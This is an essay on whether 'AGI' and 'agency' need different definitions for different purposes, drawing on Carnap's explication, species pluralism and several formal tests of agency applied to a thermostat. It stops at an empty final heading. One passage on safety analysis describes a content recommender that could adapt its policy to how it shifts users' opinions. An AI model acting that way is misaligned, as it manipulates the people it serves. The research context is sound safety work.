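# Whether general intelligence and agency need different definitions for different purposes

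## What it means for a purpose to need its own definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for artificial intelligence of broad competence, in contrast to software that does one job well. Agency is, roughly, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Researchers, companies and lawmakers use both terms but draw their boundaries in different places. Some philosophers and scientists consider this a confusion that one good definition would clear up. Others think that a lawyer and a biologist may each be right to draw the boundary where they do, and still others would rather drop the terms.

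People disagree about whether the language models of 2025, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, are AGI. Some define AGI as a system that outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. They point to the models' writing, coding and analysis, and conclude that AGI has arrived. Thirty-three authors also used a well-educated adult as their yardstick but concluded that it hasn't. They required a system to match that adult's cognitive versatility, and took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological theory of how human abilities divide up. Their tests gave a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that draw on dense knowledge but critically weak at storing long-term memories. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked the claim that AGI has arrived against five families of definition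 and found that only the performance-based family supported it. One author did all of that scoring, with no second rater, but the disagreement doesn't depend on fine scoring. Both sides can accept that the models code well and store memories badly, and still disagree about whether such a system counts as AGI.

The term's history helps explain how one word came to cover both views. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some computer scientists thought their field had narrowed too far, toward single-task machines such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They wanted a name for the older ambition of a broadly capable machine, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularized "AGI" in 2002, according to Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)*.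 Goertzel's loose definition included self-understanding, autonomous self-control and the ability to learn to solve unforeseen problems. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considers the term "a pejorative" aimed at everyone else's research. A term coined to contrast with single-task machines rules out a chess machine but does much less to specify what counts as AGI. Mitchell notes that as robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks and came to cover what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

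### Extensions, tests and Carnap's third way

Philosophers call the set of things a definition applies to its extension. Two definitions can differ in meaning and still share an extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "George Washington" and "the first President of the United States", which refer to the same person, although somebody else could have held the office first. The two definitions of AGI above presumably shared an extension in 1990, the empty set, because no machine satisfied either. Their difference in meaning didn't matter until somebody built a machine that satisfied one but not the other. So agreement about old cases is poor evidence that people mean the same thing by a word.

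An operationalization is a rule that turns a definition into something testable. To test whether a system is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", Aguilera Briones points out, a tester still has to decide which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Google DeepMind researchers faced this problem in 2023 when they proposed a set of levels and rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI", the level for systems that match or slightly beat a person without special skills across many kinds of mental work. Scientific American reports that they did not specify the tasks or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. Two laboratories could therefore share that definition, pick different tests and announce opposite results. A better test might settle their disagreement, but people who disagree about the definition itself would still disagree even if they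 had all the results.

Whether an objection to a definition is a good one depends on what the definition is meant to do. A descriptive definition reports how people use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so it would make no sense to object that raimexes are really something else. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a third activity, explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that is fit for a task. The logician Alan Ross Anderson called the result a "good thing to mean" by the term. An explication respects some central uses of the old word but may depart from the rest.

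Carnap listed four criteria for the replacement, all matters of degree. It should be more exact than the original, similar enough to do the original's job, fruitful for theory, and as simple as the other three allow. Some similarity can be given up, as in Carnap's own example of whales, which everyday speakers once counted as fish and biologists excluded because the narrower category was more useful in research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pluto, where redefining "planet" kept eight of the familiar nine and made the term considerably clearer. Most proposed definitions of AGI seem to be explications, even when they are presented as descriptions. If so, "that isn't what the word means" is a weak objection, and it is much better to ask what anyone can do with the concept.

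One of Carnap's own explications ended with two replacements for one word. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. Write P(H) for the probability of H before the evidence and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains, "confirms" can mean either of these:

- absolute confirmation: P(H | E) > t, for some fixed threshold t
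- incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H)

If the threshold t for absolute confirmation is 0.9, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.20 confirms it incrementally but not absolutely. Evidence that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95 confirms it absolutely but not incrementally, so neither kind of confirmation implies the other. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that some of these assumptions are about absolute confirmation and others about incremental confirmation, and that the absurd conclusion follows only if the two are confused. He had confused them himself in places in the first edition of his book. "Confirms" has no single correct meaning. The absolute notion is useful when one wants to know how likely a theory is, and the incremental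 notion when one wants to know whether an experiment has supported it.

Peter Strawson objected that a philosopher who explicates a concept has changed the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap replied that the original problem often arises from imprecise language, so replacing that language with something clearer is all the solution it needs. Strawson's objection still has some force here. Someone who wants to know whether machines will soon do whatever people can do can't find out from a high score under a definition that counts different systems as generally intelligent.

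### One definition, several, or none

Monism is the view that one definition is correct, or at least best for all serious purposes. Its best support comes from natural kinds, which are categories that reflect how the world is organized, so knowing that something belongs to one lets us predict how it will behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, gold's atomic structure is responsible for its disposition to melt at certain temperatures, and anyone who knows that structure can predict and explain gold's other properties. A jeweler and a chemist can use the same definition of gold even though they want it for different ends. Some researchers think that intelligence is likewise one capacity, measurable on one scale. There is some evidence for this in people, since those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists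 attribute the pattern to a general factor, "g". Others dispute this, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists and argues that there can be trade-offs between abilities. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Even if g is real, a correlation across human beings may not carry over to machines, and the uneven abilities of the 2025 models give us reason to doubt that it does.

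Pluralists hold that several definitions can be legitimate even if they cover different cases, because they serve different purposes. They argue that the harm done by drawing a definition's boundary in the wrong place depends on what people use the definition for.

Eliminativists would replace "AGI" with names for more specific properties or events. They argue that the term only adds confusion when one can say "stores new memories for months" or "does an accountant's job unaided" instead. Gopnik calls it little more than "a very good marketing slogan", and some who write about forecasts propose dropping it. But the term is hard to give up. At the end of *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun judges that AGI is more a worldview than a technology, but admits that she will probably keep saying "building AGI" because it is good shorthand.

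Two arguments for pluralism are often made together but need separate support. One concerns the tasks a definition serves. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four jobs that a definition of AGI might do: settling publicly whether a system counts as AGI, giving people a shared vocabulary, supporting forecasts, and triggering protective measures early. A regulator with the last job will rationally accept false alarms, since a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary precaution. A tribunal that must decide whether someone has gained or lost a legal right cannot accept them as readily. The two could know and agree on every fact about a model and still want different thresholds.

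The other argument is that one label may group systems that behave alike for different reasons and will therefore stop behaving alike when conditions change. Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam on these grounds. A high score does not distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly, and only the second should cope with an unfamiliar problem. This is a reason to split the category even if everyone has the same purpose. For example, an investor who cares only about next year's performance would want to know which kind of system was on offer.

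Having several definitions also causes problems. An announcement that AGI is near means little to a reader who cannot tell which definition the speaker has in mind, and the confusion does more harm when the term appears in a regulation. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all of the definitions is "simply impossible". Companies can also choose the definition that their product already meets, or the one that lets them avoid regulation. Sun reports complaints that definitions have been getting weaker to suit current models. A definition isn't wrong just because its proponents have a stake in the result, as Aguilera Briones notes, but that stake gives outsiders a reason to ask who set the threshold and who can revise it. Monism would not solve this problem, because whoever wrote the single official definition would have even more to gain from it.

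The philosopher W. B. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when competent users keep disagreeing about how to apply it because it mixes description with appraisal. His examples came from politics, art and morality. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several features of such concepts, leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, and predicts that better evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute. That prediction seems right, and it is a particular problem for pluralists, who would like to give each party its own labeled concept, such as "AGI for forecasting" or "AGI for contracts". A party that wants the prestige of having built AGI will not be satisfied with a qualified label.

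### What biologists did with "species"

Biologists have disagreed for decades about how to define "species" in much the same way. Ernst Mayr advocated defining a species as a group of organisms that interbreed, or could interbreed, with one another but not with outsiders. Other definitions use ancestry, so that the members of a species descend from a common set of ancestors that began a new branch of the evolutionary tree. An organism that reproduces only asexually belongs to no species under Mayr's definition, as he accepted, but it can belong to one under the ancestry definitions because it has ancestors and a place on a branch.

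Dupré (1999), in *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account of Species*, traces such cases to two goals that biologists had hoped to meet with one system of categories. They wanted the categories to store information, so that anyone who hears "fox" knows a lot about the animal, and to map the course of evolution. They had a decent reason to expect the interbreeding definition to do both. Populations that cannot exchange genes should grow apart in form, so the boundaries that matter to evolution would also be visible to a field naturalist.

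American oaks are the standard exception to defining a species by interbreeding. Several kinds have apparently lived in the same areas for millions of years and hybridized, exchanging significant amounts of genetic material, yet they have stayed distinct. The biologist Michael Ghiselin was happy to call them one large and diverse species. Dupré replies that this saves the definition but makes it less useful, since a botanist learns much less about a tree from "oak of the big hybridizing species" than from its ordinary name. Blackberries and bacteria are also hard to divide into species. Blackberries vary enormously without sharp breaks, and bacteria pass genes between lineages, so their family tree looks more like a net.

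Dupré, a pluralist about classification, concludes that there is no uniquely correct way to classify organisms and that different schemes will suit different theoretical and practical purposes. Critics feared that biologists would then be unable to understand one another. He proposes a compromise that people who argue about AGI might consider. Biologists would keep the word "species" for one general-purpose classification that everyone can use, and specialists would devise other units, under other names, for special work. Pluralists disagree about whether the categories are real. Philip Kitcher combined pluralism with realism about species, while P. Kyle Stanford, in *For Pluralism and Against Realism About Species*, treats the groupings as relative to the explanatory interests that biologists have at a particular time. On a view like Stanford's, the right boundary could move because researchers'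 interests had changed, even if the organisms had not.

The best monist reply comes from Kevin de Queiroz, who holds that a species is a lineage of connected populations that evolves separately from other such lineages, and that nothing more is necessary. In de Queiroz (2005), *Ernst Mayr and the modern concept of species*, the inability to interbreed becomes a property that a species may have or lack, and the older definitions become different lines of evidence for one thing. They can conflict because two lineages that have parted may lose the ability to interbreed, acquire visible differences or move into different habitats at different times. *A foundation monograph of Ipomoea (Convolvulaceae) in the New World*, a study of the morning glories and their relatives, notes that these changes need not all occur, or occur together, or follow a regular order. Two biologists who examine the same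 pair of populations midway can therefore disagree about whether they are separate species without having found two kinds of thing. Hey (2006), in *On the failure of modern species concepts*, blames much of the dispute between monists and pluralists on a habit that began with Mayr in 1942, of treating procedures for identifying species as concepts of what species are.

Critics reply that de Queiroz's definition is so abstract that all the old disagreements come back when a taxonomist has to choose a test. Conix (2022), in *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm*, grants the point but suggests that the proposal "resolves" the problem without solving it, because biologists who agree on what they are looking for can work on improving their methods. Choosing a method still takes judgement. *Two Invaders Instead of One*, a study of small invasive beetles, declines to call the American and African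 populations of one beetle two species, although an ocean separates them, because distance alone does not show separate evolution.

Aguilera Briones argues that three prominent ways to measure AGI do not estimate one quantity: "They are three quantities." That may be true, but conflicting results don't prove it, since the species definitions also conflict and de Queiroz can still explain them by one underlying process. His reply is persuasive, where it is, because he names the process and explains why some of its signs can appear without others. A monist about AGI likewise has to name the property that exam performance, long-term memory and speed of learning are all signs of, and explain why a machine would show one of them years before another. If nobody can name such a property, AGI looks less like the oaks and more like the bacteria, where even the single lineage is hard to find.

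### A test for splitting a concept

A difference between two groups is not enough to justify two concepts, because any two objects differ in countless ways. Dupré observes that finer categories always carry more information but also take more effort to learn and pass on, so division should stop where the extra information no longer justifies the extra effort. A workable test for splitting a concept is whether the subgroups support different predictions or call for different actions.

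The two senses of "confirms" easily pass this test, because merging them produces Hempel's absurd result. The two systems with the same bar exam score also pass, because one should cope with a novel case and the other probably won't. A dispute over whether AGI requires success on 90 or 91 percent of some list of tasks fails unless a prediction or a decision depends on the extra percentage point. The two halves of the test, prediction and decision, also match the two arguments for pluralism. Differences in cause lead to different predictions. The regulator and the tribunal may predict exactly the same behavior from a model, but they need different thresholds because they must act differently.

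The test has a weakness, because anyone can invent a purpose to justify a category they already wanted, and a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to do so. Aguilera Briones requires those who set public thresholds to state them in advance and not to apply revisions to results that are already known. The same rule could cover purposes and would offer some protection. If a forecaster or a firm says beforehand what its definition is for, and what it will do differently depending on whether a system meets it, outsiders at least have something to check.

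## The thermostat: four definitions of an agent and their verdicts

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on when the room is too cold. If agency is roughly the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, a thermostat seems to have it. But few people would be comfortable calling it an agent, so philosophers and computer scientists have long used it as a borderline case.

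Two other objects help distinguish the definitions. One is a broken thermostat that sends the command "20°" whatever the room's temperature or the dial's setting. (If only the dial had jammed, the device would still regulate the room's temperature, so it would be a working thermostat with a single setting.) The other is a rock, which may roll down a hill or come to rest where it blocks a pipe.

### A norm of its own

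The most demanding of the four definitions comes from cognitive scientists who start with very simple forms of life. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most existing definitions rely on words such as "perception", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. A well-known AI textbook, for instance, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat easily meets this definition, since it has a thermometer and a switch. Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed three conditions that a system must meet to do something by itself, according to its own goals or norms.

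Barandiaran and colleagues call one condition individuality. A system must mark itself off from its surroundings instead of relying on an observer to do so. A gas in a container fails because the container sets its limits, while a living cell passes because it keeps producing the membrane that encloses it. A clock's parts hold together mechanically, but which of them belong to the clock "as a clock" depends on someone who uses it to measure time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent's boundary always needed an observer to draw it, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, leading to an infinite regress. A thermostat looks much more like the clock than the cell, because whether it includes the wiring in the wall or the boiler depends on the observer.

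A system must also be the active source of its dealings with the environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still steers. They also considered statistical measures of influence. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way, so measurements of the descent would barely distinguish an action from an accident. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

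- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. Q stands for all the conditions that constrain their interaction, and p for those the system can alter during some interval T. The equations for S and E treat the two alike, but in the equation for p, the change depends on the system alone. For example, a diver's legs change p from standing on solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

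A thermostat arguably meets this condition, since its switch changes how the room exchanges heat with the boiler. But a modeler could also treat the position of the switch as part of S, and then the thermostat and the room just affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the line between altering a parameter and interacting through variables is often the modeler's choice.

Their remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its interactions by a norm that it generates or has made its own, so that it can succeed or fail. Planets do not meet this condition because they cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they are not regulated by any norm that the body generates. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies the kitten's norm, but the mother performs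 the action. A bacterium that swims toward its food meets all three conditions, because it drives the movement itself and its metabolism depends on the result.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe the kind of organization that would satisfy all three. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and helps sustain at least one other, and in which any process would run down if isolated from the rest. The network counts as an agent if it adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Life is sufficient for this but not necessary, and they suggest that a self-sustaining pattern of neural activity or a set of habits might also qualify.

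They do not discuss thermostats, but their definition implies that a thermostat is not an agent. They say that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as one optimizing a function that somebody else has fixed, should not serve as a model of agency. The householder sets the thermostat's dial, and if the room stays cold, only the householder suffers. The broken thermostat fails for the same reason, and it doesn't regulate the room either. The rock also fails, because it generates no norm and does nothing to maintain itself.

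The definition therefore puts the working thermostat, the broken one and the rock in one class. That suits someone who wants to understand how the first cells began to act, or to build an artificial system that acts on its own behalf. It doesn't help a heating engineer, who needs to tell a working thermostat from a broken one. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably accept this limitation, since they call their definition "minimal" and do not expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran keeps to the organizational view, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and argues that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. By that distinction, a heated room that settles near 20° has presumably reached only an equilibrium.

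### Useful to treat as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead from how an observer predicts what a thing will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains his distinction between the physical stance and the intentional stance. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the laws of physics and the thing's composition. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its supposed beliefs and desires. There is also a design stance, which means predicting from how somebody designed the thing to work. On this approach, it makes sense to call something an agent when the intentional stance is a good way to predict it.

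It isn't useful to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. This predicts that the stone will go down but not that it will follow a parabola, and anyone who can explain the parabola by Newton's laws doesn't need the desire. Describing a desire is much more useful for a program that plays a game well. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, which plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short and predicts a good deal.

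Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. We can say that it turns the heating on whenever the temperature is below the setting, or that it tries to keep the room close to the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The broken thermostat should lose even this marginal status, because "it sends out 20°" already predicts everything it will ever do. Adding that it wants to send out 20° would not improve the prediction.

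The intentional stance works well for quick prediction. A guest who knows nothing about the thermostat's wiring can use it to predict what will happen if somebody opens a window. But its usefulness depends on what observers know and how easily they can apply the alternatives, and an engineer with the circuit diagram may never need it. It also leaves out how a system produces its behavior, so it will not show whether the system would still pursue the apparent goal in unfamiliar conditions.

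### Agent or device, by Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. Their observer is a program that compares two hypotheses about a system, given a record of its inputs and outputs. The device hypothesis is that some rule maps the inputs and outputs so far directly to the next output. The agent hypothesis is that the system has a goal, represented as a function that assigns a value to outcomes, and follows a nearly optimal policy for that goal. "Nearly optimal" means that it picks one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Because the goal or rule is not given in advance, the program averages over many goals for the agent hypothesis and many rules for the device hypothesis.

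Write M_g for the probability that the average over agents gives to the observed actions, and M_d for the probability that the average over devices gives to them. If the observer thinks the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose a system performs ten actions, and the agent hypothesis gives each action a probability of 0.9 while the device hypothesis gives each a probability of 0.7. The whole record then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.349, if the system is an agent and 0.7¹⁰, about 0.028, if it is a device, a ratio of about 12.3. An observer who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now believe the system is an agent with probability 12.3/13.3, or about 0.93.

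An observer who thought only one such object in twenty was an agent began with odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 12.3 gives odds of about 0.65 to 1, or a probability of about 0.39. Both observers saw the same ten actions and agreed about how well each hypothesis predicted them, but only one of them thinks the system is probably an agent. More evidence would bring their estimates closer. After twenty actions of the same kind, the doubtful observer's probability would be about 0.89.

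Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells with walls and four colored balloons in fixed places. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path that the experimenter chooses. A device in this world reacts only to the contents of the cell in front of it and to its own last move, which makes 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each hypothesis gave to the path, so a lower score is a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

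| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changes its goal partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
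| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

Most of these results agree with intuition. The result for the clumsy route to the blue balloon is especially encouraging, because a method that recognized only perfect planners would be of little use with real animals or people. The random path is more awkward because it follows neither a rule nor a goal. Both hypotheses fit it badly, but the program has no third option, so it classifies the triangle as a device with a probability of 0.92.

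Two results depend heavily on which hypotheses the program included. The wall-following triangle might be said to want to avoid walls, but the program could not have assigned it that goal, because all four available goals were balloons. Orseau and colleagues fairly reply that the triangle seems less like an agent once a simple reactive rule describes its movement. For the path with the change of goal, the program overwhelmingly favored the agent hypothesis, with an agent score of 30.30, when that hypothesis allowed agents to change their minds occasionally. When the hypothesis required an agent to keep one goal throughout, the agent score was 92.14, and the program favored the device hypothesis by a factor of about a trillion.

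Letting the observer consider every possible rule does not remove such choices. Orseau and colleagues discuss an ideal version in which a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler rules count for more. But a rule can itself contain a goal and a program for pursuing it. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and because that description is only longer by a fixed amount, the device hypothesis can never score much worse than the agent hypothesis. They also consider giving less weight to rules that take longer to compute, but this scheme does not count the time agents spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by giving goals a smaller weight, 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. That correction may be sensible, but it is still a choice, and it can affect the verdict on borderline cases.

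The paper does not test the program on a thermostat, but its discussion suggests that the program would give roughly equal probabilities to agent and device, because the rule and the goal are about equally simple and predict the same switching. Further observation would not help, so the observer's final probability would depend almost entirely on the initial one. The program would classify the broken thermostat as a device if the available goals are all about the temperature of the room. If the observer also allows "send out 20°" as a goal, the agent hypothesis also fits perfectly.

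### What if the heater cooled the room?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to the Bayesian method in *Discovering Agents*. If a system has only a few possible behaviors, as when it makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behavior already has a very short description, and attributing a goal to it can't shorten that description much. The more serious objection is that the method uses only what a system actually does. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, so an observer who looks only for optimal results might take it for an agent, even though it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues instead propose calling a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

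"Discovering Agents" explains the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of a strip of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). Because the floor is icy, it ends up where it intended (X) with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a reward (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese. Going right therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will start going left.

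An ordinary causal graph has arrows from D to X and from X to U, which show that the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects the reward. The graph doesn't show why the mouse chooses as it does. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the three. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes either the ice or the cheese mechanism while holding the other fixed. If the decision rule responds, the graph gets an arrow from the changed mechanism to the decision rule. The mouse's decision rule responds to both, so it has an arrow from each.

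Further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to the cheese too, which shows that it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences. An algorithm uses such results to label D as a decision and U as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally, that the experimenter can make the necessary changes, and that agents can learn about those changes. These assumptions exclude some interesting cases. For example, if a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, the algorithm reports one agent instead of two.

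For a thermostat, let D be its command to the heater, X the heat the heater delivers, and U how close the room comes to the setting. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. Its rule has not changed, so there is no arrow to the mechanism of D, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. A more elaborate thermostat that uses a fixed formula to calculate how hard to run the heater would also fail the test, and might even run the heater harder as the room got colder. A thermostat that checked whether its commands warmed the room, and reversed them if they didn't, would itself pass the test.

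The verdict changes if the system includes the process that created the thermostat. Designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. The rule then does respond to the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't if it can no longer change.

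It seems wrong to call the thermostat and its designers an agent, since the designers do all the adapting and the same reasoning would make a doorstop part of an agent, but the test still seems useful. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple systems often owe most of their goal-directedness to whatever made them, and that including the maker shows what the system is for. The two verdicts also support different predictions. If the heater runs backward, the verdict on the thermostat alone lets us predict that it will go on chilling the house tonight, while the verdict on the thermostat with its designers lets us predict that the company's next model will suit the new heater.

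Some objects still fail the test when their makers are included. If the broken thermostat's fault was accidental, its output stays at 20° whatever its designers knew about heaters, so it fails with or without them. The rock in the pipe has no maker to include, so it fails too. But suppose a plumber had cut a physically identical stone to block the pipe. The plumber would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe, so the stone and the plumber together pass.

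Kenton and colleagues developed the test for safety analysis, where it matters whether a system is trying to influence something or does so without trying. One of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with others a content recommender that optimizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it has this incentive depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the model, and with it the recommender's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which the diagram in the original proposal did not show.

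Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base a graded definition, "functional agency", on this work. They consider only the installed thermostat and exclude it because it cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They say their definition differs from Barandiaran and colleagues' because it concerns how freely a system finds the means to a goal, regardless of who chose the goal. A self-correcting thermostat could therefore have a lot of functional agency even if the householder set all its goals.

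### Does the observer decide?

So far, the verdict on the thermostat has depended on where one draws its boundary, what the observer initially believes and which goals are on the list of possibilities. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions into four properties by separating goals from adaptation, and argue that establishing any of the four requires a prior choice. These choices make up a reference frame, which consists of a boundary, a reference for the source of action (such as a set of causal variables), a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful and a standard for what counts as adaptation.

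They illustrate the boundary problem with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. Software raises the same difficulty because one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers, and quantities such as the best available policy can change with that choice.

For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that the choice of variables in a model affects which ones are identified as decisions. If a modeler leaves out the real goal, the algorithm labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal. Kenton and colleagues also describe a learning system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how good those actions will be. In a detailed graph the actor and the critic are separate agents, but in a coarser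 graph the whole system is one agent.

In their argument about goals, Abel and colleagues observe that one can always describe the broken thermostat as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. One could likewise say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's goal from its behavior, faces a mathematical version of this problem. A goal that assigns zero value to every outcome is consistent with any behavior, since no action is better than any other. Researchers therefore need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to exclude uninteresting answers.

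"Adaptation" is similarly ambiguous. A thermostat heats a room at 17° but not at 21°, which could be called adapting to the temperature. It could also be said never to adapt, because it always follows the same rule, "on below 20°, off above". Kenton and colleagues count only changes in the rule as adaptation, but an engineer who wants a steady temperature has no reason to be so strict.

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame "arbitrary". If they mean that different people can reasonably make different choices, the examples support them. That doesn't mean the choices are equally good for a given question, because specifying the question settles most of the frame. A householder who worries that an electrician has connected the heater backward has to draw the boundary around the installed device, because the designers won't be there to help. A manufacturer planning for a new kind of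 heater has to include the designers.

Even if each property depends on a frame, the verdict may not, because Abel and colleagues require an agent to have all the properties. Suppose that a device has a meaningful goal but doesn't adapt in one frame, and adapts but has no meaningful goal in another. Both properties depend on the frame, but the device is not an agent in either. The verdict on the thermostat does change depending on whether its designers are included. For the rock, Abel and colleagues offer some playful goals but no frame in which it meets all the conditions at once. Perhaps it fails in every frame that anyone would seriously use. If so, one would still need a frame to judge the rock, but any of those frames would give the same verdict.

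A formal theory could settle how often the choice of reference frame matters. Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical, with no formal proof or rigorous definition of a reference frame. They also have no rule for choosing a frame, although they suggest that Dennett's criterion of usefulness might become one. In physics, a passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. This doesn't make motion a matter of taste, because a formula converts one description into the other. Abel and colleagues provide no such conversion for agency, so for now two researchers with different frames can do little more than state their choices and compare them.

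Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because, they argue, it makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, and so not an objective feature of anything. Barandiaran and colleagues' older regress argument also counts against frame-dependence, since a bacterium would maintain its membrane even if no observer drew a line around it.

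This is a good objection to the view that a system becomes an agent because somebody looks at it in a certain way, but a much weaker one to the view that one must say what one is measuring. "This thermostat keeps the same rule when its heater starts to cool the room" is a claim about the thermostat that anyone can check. The observer chooses whether to make "agent" depend on that fact. If self-maintenance turned out to mark a natural kind, that would be a good reason to prefer Barandiaran and colleagues' boundary for many purposes, and the choice would hardly be arbitrary.

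Kagan and colleagues present their own measure as more objective. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but transform information by fixed rules, and Class III systems change those rules as a result of their own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, although belonging to Class III isn't enough. They list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II. But engineers call control that is either fully on or fully off "bang-bang", so the same sort of device seems to appear in both classes. This may be because many thermostats keep heating until the room is slightly warmer than the temperature at which they switched on. A model of the thermostat has a little memory only if it includes this gap. The thermostat isn't in Class III either way, so it isn't an agent, but whether it belongs to Class I or Class II depends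 on how one describes it.

### The verdicts side by side

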